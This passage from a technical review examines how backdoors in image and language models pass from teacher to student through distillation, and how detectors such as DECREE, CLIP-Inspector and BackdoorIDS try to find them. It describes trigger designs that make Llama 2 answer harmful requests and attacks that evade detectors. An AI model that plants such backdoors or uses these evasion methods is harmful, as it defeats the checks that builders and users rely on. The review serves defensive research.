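where ℓ is the ordinary loss for the true class y, D measures the difference between the two sets of softened probabilities, and α sets the balance.

This formula depends on the teacher only through its outputs on the distillation inputs. If a backdoored teacher and a clean one gave identical outputs on all of those inputs, students trained in the same way from the same starting weights would be identical, even if the teachers responded differently to a trigger. Frozen layers, by contrast, carry their response to the trigger into the student whether or not that response ever shows up on the builder's data.

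### Four backdoors that disappeared

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* directly tests on ImageNet whether a student inherits its teacher's backdoor. The researchers planted backdoors in ResNet-50 teachers, then used only clean images to distill each one into a smaller ResNet-18. The table gives target-class rates. DAR is the paper's own attack.

| Backdoor | Success in teacher | Success in student | Student's clean accuracy |
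|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 99.1% | 0.1% | 71.0% |
| Blend (a faint overlay) | 99.9% | 0.1% | 70.4% |
| Refool (a reflection) | 97.7% | 0.8% | 70.5% |
| WaNet (a slight warping) | 100.0% | 0.1% | 70.8% |
| DAR, patch version | 100.0% | 96.2% | 68.5% |
| DAR, frequency version | 100% | 96.7% | 70.1% |

A model with no backdoor would assign about 0.1% of pictures to any one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so three of the four standard backdoors had no measurable effect. The pattern was the same in a second pair of networks, where all four standard backdoors were below 1% in the student and the two versions of DAR were at 94.8% and 99.0%.

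The comparison with frozen-layer students is not perfectly matched, because the researchers did not build any from the same teachers. But the distilled students kept the teacher's task, including the target class, which should have made the attack easier than it would have been with a new task.

### Triggers that clean data already contain

DAR survives because many clean pictures already contain a close match to its trigger. In the patch version, the attacker looks for a small corner patch that many pictures nearly share, such as a plain dark corner. The frequency version uses broad patterns of light and colour. The attacker changes only the labels of the matching pictures, trains the teacher on them, and later adds that patch or pattern to other pictures to activate the backdoor.

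About 5% of pictures match the patch, so the backdoor affects the teacher's output on roughly one in twenty of the pictures used for distillation. It also lowers the teacher's accuracy. If the teacher misclassifies the matching pictures, and would otherwise have got 76.7% of them right, its accuracy should fall by about 3.8 points, close to the measured fall of 3.6 points. Such a teacher would also assign about 5% of ordinary pictures to a single class, some fifty times the normal share, which a builder could notice by counting its predictions for each class.

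Both versions also worked when the distillation pictures came from outside ImageNet. They succeeded 100% of the time with everyday photographs from another collection, COCO. With computer-generated pictures, they succeeded 94.8% and 100% of the time, but the students trained on those pictures classified only about 15% of clean pictures correctly.

Both versions fell to 0% when the researchers distilled on a subset of ImageNet that left out the target class. They attribute this to the loss of the pictures that match the trigger. That explanation fits the patch version less well than the frequency version, whose matching pictures came more heavily from certain classes. The patch version's matching pictures were spread more evenly, so many should have remained. A student that never learned to predict the missing class would also score zero, whatever it had learned about the trigger.

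The paper's channel measurements are better evidence for the general idea. When channels were ranked by their contribution on clean pictures, the eight that mattered most to each standard backdoor fell between the 1st and 22nd percentiles, while the eight that mattered most to DAR fell between the 42nd and 57th, in both teachers and students. Training on clean pictures therefore pushes the student to reproduce what DAR's channels do but does little to make it reproduce the others, whereas freezing the layers would have preserved both.

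*INK* (2023) had already used natural image patterns in a similar way. Its backdoor worked about as well in distilled students as in their teachers, while four standard backdoors mostly failed to transfer.

In language models, common words can also carry a backdoor from teacher to student. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six existing backdoors that make Llama 2 answer harmful requests. These worked on 10–93% of requests in the teachers but on at most 5.7% in students distilled on Alpaca, whose instructions rarely contain the triggers. The researchers then built a trigger from three words that are common separately but seldom occur together. Each word alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the harmful answer, usually without changing what it writes. With this trigger, the student answered 25.3% of harmful requests, compared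 with 5.1% without it.

De Muri and colleagues also removed every Alpaca example that contained any of the three words, then gradually restored the examples. The backdoor passed to the student more strongly as they restored more of them. This is good evidence for their explanation, because only the distillation data changed.

### A backdoor that alters ordinary answers

A student can inherit a backdoor whose trigger resembles nothing in the clean data if the backdoor changes the teacher's outputs on clean pictures. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, created such a backdoor by fine-tuning a clean teacher on pictures with a faint noise trigger, at a hundredth of the original learning rate.

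The learning rate strongly affected whether the backdoor passed to the student. At the original rate, or a tenth of it, the backdoor worked every time in a CIFAR-10 teacher but hardly passed to the student. At a hundredth, it worked in the student on 97.4% of triggered pictures from other classes. Wang and Zhao suggest that fast training keeps the backdoor separate from the ordinary task, whereas slow training mixes the two, so that even the outputs on clean pictures are slightly biased. The teacher's accuracy on clean pictures is consistent with this explanation, falling from 89.5% at a tenth of the original rate to 87.2% at a hundredth.

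Their main experiments include students of a clean teacher, a control that many backdoor studies lack. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of trigger worked on only 3.4–3.7% of pictures in these students, compared with 93.1–99.2% in students of the backdoored teacher. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the backdoored teacher's students gave the target class for 69.7–81.4% of triggered pictures.

Even a plain white patch worked 75.3% of the time in a CIFAR-10 student when Wang and Zhao planted it this way. A similar kind of trigger had stopped working in the ImageNet test, so the way the attacker trains the teacher seems to matter as well as the trigger's appearance.

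Wang and Zhao used the same control to re-examine ADBA, an older attack on distillation. In their version, the trigger alone fooled clean CIFAR-10 models about 94–96% of the time, so the attack's success in students may not have come from the teacher.

### When the distillation data are artificial or poisoned

Some builders can't get data like the teacher's, so they distil on artificial or unrelated pictures. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this with ten backdoored CIFAR-10 teachers. Distillation on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures did not pass on the backdoors. Three methods that used no such pictures each passed on between three and eight of the ten, with attack success rates above 90%.

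Two of the methods generate pictures on which the teacher and student disagree as much as possible, because those should teach the student most. But the two models also disagree strongly about pictures that contain the trigger, so these methods can generate pictures containing something like the trigger. With one such method, a grid-shaped trigger worked 96.9% of the time in the student, compared with 4.3% after distillation on clean pictures.

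The third method used pieces of one large photograph, without any search, and still passed on two of the backdoors almost perfectly. Hong, Zeng and colleagues suggest that random patterns in the pieces can resemble a noisy trigger. Pictures without a deliberate trigger may therefore still be unsafe, especially if they look unlike the data the teacher was made for.

An attacker can also tamper with the distillation data and leave the teacher clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) first tried the usual method of adding a white square to images and changing their labels. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked almost every time when the student learned only from the labels (α = 0), but almost never when it learned only from the clean teacher (α = 1). The square didn't change the teacher's predictions, so imitating the teacher cancelled the effect of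 the false labels.

Ma and colleagues then altered pictures of deer until the clean teacher mistook them for frogs, and added the square to those, so the teacher's predictions matched the labels. The resulting students classified 99% of ordinary deer pictures as frogs when the square was added, even at α = 1, compared with 3–4% for students distilled on clean data. In a separate test, replacing only a tenth of the deer pictures, or 1% of the whole training set, still worked about 75% of the time. A clean teacher protects the student only on inputs that the teacher classifies correctly.

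### Probabilities reveal more than text

A student language model can learn from the text its teacher writes or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, using teachers that refused 99–100% of requests containing a trigger. The trigger again consisted of common words, and the students learned from ordinary instructions. The table shows how often the students refused triggered requests.

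| Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The text contains only the tokens the teacher chose, so a small rise in the probability of refusing usually doesn't show in it, whereas the teacher's probabilities include that rise at every position. When Mansurov and colleagues used number sequences instead of instructions, even training on probabilities produced refusal rates of only 2.0–9.0%.

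### Backdoors hidden in unrelated outputs

A student sometimes inherits a backdoor from number sequences generated by its teacher, through an effect called subliminal learning. In this effect, the student picks up a trait from teacher outputs that seem unrelated to it, such as a preference for owls from lists of numbers.

In an exploratory experiment, a Llama 3.1 8B teacher talked about owls when a prompt began with "mango". Students trained on its answers to other prompts, with any mention of owls filtered out, inherited a weak form of this behaviour but not its trigger. Without "mango" in the prompt, they named owls as their favourite animal more often than control students did, and adding the word seemed to make them less likely to name owls.

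This result is very preliminary because it comes from four students, one model and one question, and adding unrelated words to the question also changed the rate considerably. The teacher sometimes mentioned owls without the trigger, so its backdoor was never fully hidden. The students may have learned a preference that already appeared in the teacher's ordinary answers.

A later and more careful test found that students can inherit the trigger too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. Students then learned from the teachers' probabilities on about 90,000 number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, and never on prompts with male names or no name. For female names that the teachers had not seen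 in training, the rate was 20.2%.

The effect was fragile. It varied from 15.0% to 38.8% across three runs, and fell to 1% or less when the researchers applied a LoRA correction of the same size to all the layers instead of only the attention layers. A student trained on text alone needed fifty times as many sequences and ended at 8.5%.

These students learned about names from data without names, which seems to contradict the idea that copied outputs carry only what the training inputs bring out. The likely reason is that teacher and student began with the same weights. Suppose the student starts at θ, the teacher is at θ + Δ, and J describes how the outputs on the training inputs change with the weights. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A first training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the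 step size. The overlap of that change with Δ is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the step moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it is relative to that direction. The student may then acquire part of a behaviour that the inputs never touch, although nothing in the argument guarantees it.

A student with different starting weights should lose this advantage. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with letter counting instead of a backdoor, and a student from another model family learned nothing from the teacher's unrelated answers. But a different family offers little protection if the inputs activate the backdoor. When De Muri and colleagues used common words to trigger answers in French, the backdoor passed from Llama 2 to Mistral and worked 68.6% of the time.

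## How can a hidden behaviour be found without retraining the whole model?

A builder who freezes layers usually lacks the data and computing power for full fine-tuning or distillation. With only a downloaded teacher, a few hundred labelled pictures and a new head, they can still search the model for a trigger before using it, or screen each input once the student is running. But the best-known checks were designed for complete classifiers and are poorly suited to a frozen teacher.

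### Searching one class at a time

Neural Cleanse, a standard check for classifiers, takes each class in turn and computes the smallest patch that makes the model assign every picture to that class. A backdoor gives the target class a shortcut, so a class that needs an unusually small patch is suspicious. The method scores how unusual each class's patch size is with an anomaly index and flags the model if any class scores above 2.

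Neural Cleanse can't reveal a latent backdoor in the teacher, because the teacher has no target class to search. Yao and colleagues instead ran it on their finished face student, which had that class. The patch it computed looked very different from the real trigger. They think the method fails because it searches from pixels to class scores, while the attack manipulates features in between. This explanation seems incomplete, since the student does connect the trigger to a class. They also judged the result by comparing the two patches and gave no anomaly index, so Neural Cleanse might still have flagged the student.

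In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the student lacks the target class. They built three students on one backdoored encoder, whose target was a photograph of the digit 1, and scanned the students with Neural Cleanse and a similar tool, ABS.

| Student's task | Has the target class | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
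|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Ten kinds of object | no | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | no | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both tools found the backdoor only in the first student, and Neural Cleanse barely detected it there. Missing it in the other two students may matter even though they have no digit class, because by the equal-features argument the trigger would probably still push most pictures into a single class.

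### Pruning and blurring

A builder could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Yao and colleagues tried fine-pruning on the face student, removing first the neurons that responded least to clean pictures. The attack's success rate began to fall only after they had removed a quarter of the neurons. By the end of the test, the student's accuracy had dropped from 91.8% to below 11.5%. A likely reason is that a latent backdoor uses the features of a real class, so the neurons it needs are also active on clean pictures. Pruning the teacher instead had no appreciable effect on the attack.

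Blurring the inputs seemed more promising, because a latent backdoor depends on a carefully computed trigger. Blurring reduced the attack's success rate faster than it reduced the student's accuracy, but by the time the success rate was below 20%, accuracy was below 65%. Accuracy might fall less in a task that depends less on fine detail than face recognition does.

### Searching for a patch that makes features alike

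Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to examine the encoder itself. It relies on a side effect of attacks like BadEncoder, which make the features of different pictures very similar once the trigger is added. The researchers measured the average similarity between the features of 1,024 random pictures, on a scale where 1 means the features point in the same direction. Adding the trigger to every picture raised the similarity from 0.22 to only 0.29 in a clean encoder, but from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

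DECREE doesn't have the trigger, so it computes a substitute:

1. It starts with a random pattern t and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. A picture x becomes (1 − m)x + mt.
2. It adjusts the pattern and the mask to make the mask as small as possible while keeping the average similarity between the altered pictures' features above 0.99.
3. It divides the size of the mask by the largest size possible for that encoder's inputs, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

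Roughly, an encoder is suspicious if a patch covering less than a tenth of the picture can give all pictures nearly the same features. Searching for such a patch requires no labels, head or guess about the target class. The search took 15–20 seconds on small encoders, and it still separated clean from backdoored encoders when the pictures came from a different collection than the encoder's training data.

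DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders (99.1%) and 2 of 111 clean ones (1.8%). All three backdoors it missed targeted a caption instead of a picture. These rates apply to strong attacks, because Feng and colleagues included picture-targeted backdoors only if they worked at least 99% of the time. A latent backdoor should leave a similar trace, since it also uses a small patch to pull all triggered pictures towards one set of features, but the main tests did not include one. To find one, the builder would have to examine the layer where the attacker planted it or a later frozen layer.

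Attackers can avoid leaving this trace. Feng and colleagues tried an attack that also penalised similarity between triggered pictures. The resulting encoder scored 0.14 and escaped detection, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, which is still high enough to be dangerous.

Liu and Zhang avoided this loss in BadVision, their attack on vision-language models. During the attack, they computed the kind of noise a search like DECREE's would find and trained the encoder to respond to it as a clean encoder would. DECREE detected BadEncoder in both encoders they tested, but BadVision's scores of 0.220 and 0.498 were close to those of the clean versions. DECREE also missed every encoder that Jin and colleagues compromised with Poison-then-Hide. A good DECREE score therefore helps rule out older attacks that use patches, but not newer ones that use faint noise.

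### Searching for faint noise

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) returns to searching class by class, but looks for faint noise over the whole picture instead of a small patch. The noise can change each pixel by at most 1.6% of its range. For each candidate class, the method uses 1,000 unlabelled pictures that belong to none of the classes. It adjusts the noise about 32 times to increase the class's lead over its nearest rival, then measures how often the noise works on other pictures. A class gets a high score if the noise works often and the search was easy. The method flags the model if one class scores at least two standard deviations above the average.

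The test covered 50 classifiers built on CLIP, with one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. The method flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and one of the ten clean ones. Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing on the same models.

Ten clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Two standard deviations is also a low threshold for a scan of 50 classes. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of clean models would have at least one class above the threshold. The scores in these tests evidently didn't follow a bell curve, but another student's might. Jindal and colleagues sensibly suggest setting the threshold with a few models known to be clean or compromised.

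In all 50 models, the image encoder was clean and frozen, and any backdoor was in a small added network that adjusts the text prompts. Evidence on compromised encoders is more limited. Jindal and colleagues report correct results for encoder backdoors with three different trigger patterns. After some adaptation, the method also flagged all five of Jin and colleagues' compromised CLIP models.

CLIP can classify pictures using any class names the user supplies, so a builder could in principle scan it for hidden behaviour before training a head. The builder would still have to guess the target, whereas in the tests it was always on the candidate list.

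The recovered noise can also help repair a model. Jindal and colleagues added it to correctly labelled pictures and trained the models on them, which cut average attack success from 84.4% to 6.1% with no loss of accuracy. But they retrained the small network that contained the backdoor. Retraining the head in this way would not remove a latent backdoor from the frozen layers.

### Training on random labels

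Zhao and colleagues developed a test that screens a text classifier's inputs while the student is in use. The builder makes a second copy of the compromised model and trains it on clean texts with random labels, using parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The copy learns nothing useful about ordinary texts from random labels, so in a two-class task its confidence in either answer should stay near 50%. The clean texts don't contain the trigger, so this training leaves the link between the trigger and the target class largely intact. If the copy is more than about 70% confident about a new text, the builder rejects that text as suspicious.

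The table shows how often the attack still worked on film-review students trained with LoRA. Without the test, it worked on 71–100% of triggered texts.

| Trigger | BERT | RoBERTa | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed sentence | 17.8% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Sentence structure | 33.0% | 7.4% | 29.0% |

Zhao and colleagues don't report separate rates for detection and false alarms. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point in RoBERTa and by up to 6.2 points in BERT, which roughly indicates how many clean texts the test rejected.

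The test was weakest against triggers based on sentence structure, probably because ordinary texts sometimes have the same structure. Training on random labels would then weaken the backdoor in the copy too, making its response less confident. When the attacker had the builder's own training data, these triggers still worked 55.3% of the time on LLaMA.

These students had the same task as the compromised model, and the test may work much less well for a new head on frozen layers. A latent backdoor gives triggered inputs the features of a real class, and a head trained on random labels should be no more confident on those features than on any others. The copy would then show no unusual confidence on triggered inputs, even though the student's properly trained head would misclassify them.

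### Masking a picture piece by piece

*BackdoorIDS* detects triggered pictures by covering progressively more of each picture and tracking how its features change. If a trigger gives every picture the same features, those features should stay the same until the trigger stops working, then change abruptly. A clean picture's features should change gradually from the start.

The method divides a picture into 256 squares and covers them one by one in random order, computing the features at each step. It stops after covering three-quarters of the squares because even a clean picture's features change abruptly beyond that point. It then groups the sets of features by distance, using the first five sets to decide how close members of a group must be. A picture whose features form more than one group is suspicious.

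The table shows the results for four attacks, one of them on two encoders. DRUPE is a version of BadEncoder that hides the features of triggered pictures among those of clean ones, and BadCLIP attacks CLIP with a computed patch. Every rejected picture counts as an error in the accuracy figures.

| Attack | Triggered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Clean accuracy without the filter | With the filter |
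|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 79.1% | 65.7% |
| DRUPE | 82.8% | 19.2% | 75.0% | 56.0% |
| BadCLIP (ResNet-50) | 93.1% | 28.4% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| BadCLIP (ViT) | 95.8% | 25.8% | 61.4% | 46.9% |
| BadVision | 97.0% | 23.8% | not applicable | not applicable |

The lower detection rate for DRUPE is less serious than it looks, because about half of the missed pictures did not activate the backdoor.

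The false alarms are a bigger problem. In these tests, 5% of the pictures carried a trigger, so among 1,000 pictures the BadEncoder test would flag about 48 of the 50 with triggers and wrongly flag about 165 clean ones. If only one picture in 1,000 carried a trigger, about one alarm in 175 would be correct. The paper reports that using more of the early steps to set the grouping distance can bring false alarms close to zero while still detecting more attacks than rival methods. A builder can choose this setting by measuring false alarms on their own clean pictures, but they can't measure how many attacks it would miss.

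All four attacks replace a picture's features with those of a target. The method might be worse at detecting backdoors that only shift the features, because masking would change those features from the start. It also needs about 190 passes through the encoder for each picture. With the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, this added 3.2 seconds to an answer that took 9.9 seconds.

*DeDe* (2024) screens inputs with a decoder, a network trained to rebuild pictures from their features and a few visible patches. If a trigger gives a picture of a cat the features of an aeroplane, the rebuilt picture will not match the original. In its own tests, *DeDe* flagged 85–100% of triggered pictures and 0–15% of clean ones.

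For each of the five attacks, however, those two rates add up to almost exactly 100%. This suggests the researchers set the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, which a builder without triggered pictures couldn't do. When *BackdoorIDS* tested the same method on BadVision, the method flagged 7.0% of triggered pictures and 29.7% of clean ones, which is worse than flagging pictures at random.

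### Checks that need no detector

Anyone who plans to quantize a student should test the quantized version, using the same software, number of bits and settings as in deployment. Experiments support this precaution for planted losses of accuracy, since an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the collapse of Hong and colleagues' quantized student. Checking accuracy on each class separately would also expose an attack on a single class. A builder who has a backdoor detector should run it on the quantized model too, because rounding can activate a backdoor.

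Comparing the student with one built on an unrelated teacher could reveal more. A trigger planted in one teacher should have little effect on the other, so the two students would disagree about most triggered inputs. They would also disagree about some clean ones. Judging by the accuracy of Yao and colleagues' face-recognition models, the students with compromised and clean teachers must have disagreed on at least 5.6% of clean pictures, and on up to 10.8% if they never made the same mistake.

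Those false-alarm rates would be lower than *BackdoorIDS* had in its main tests, but the method requires training a second head and running two models. The backdoor studies used students of clean teachers as laboratory controls and did not measure how well such a comparison detects attacks, so for now it is only a reasonable precaution. It would fail if both teachers came from the same compromised model, or if the trigger was strong enough to work on a clean one.

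Checking a teacher's origin is another reasonable precaution, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists protecting a model's provenance as a defence against tampering. The builder should get the file's hash from the publisher, not from the page that linked to the download, though this does not protect against a dishonest publisher.

For the same reason, the builder shouldn't automatically follow the publisher's advice on which layers to freeze. Yao and colleagues' tests with different numbers of frozen layers give this precaution some support.
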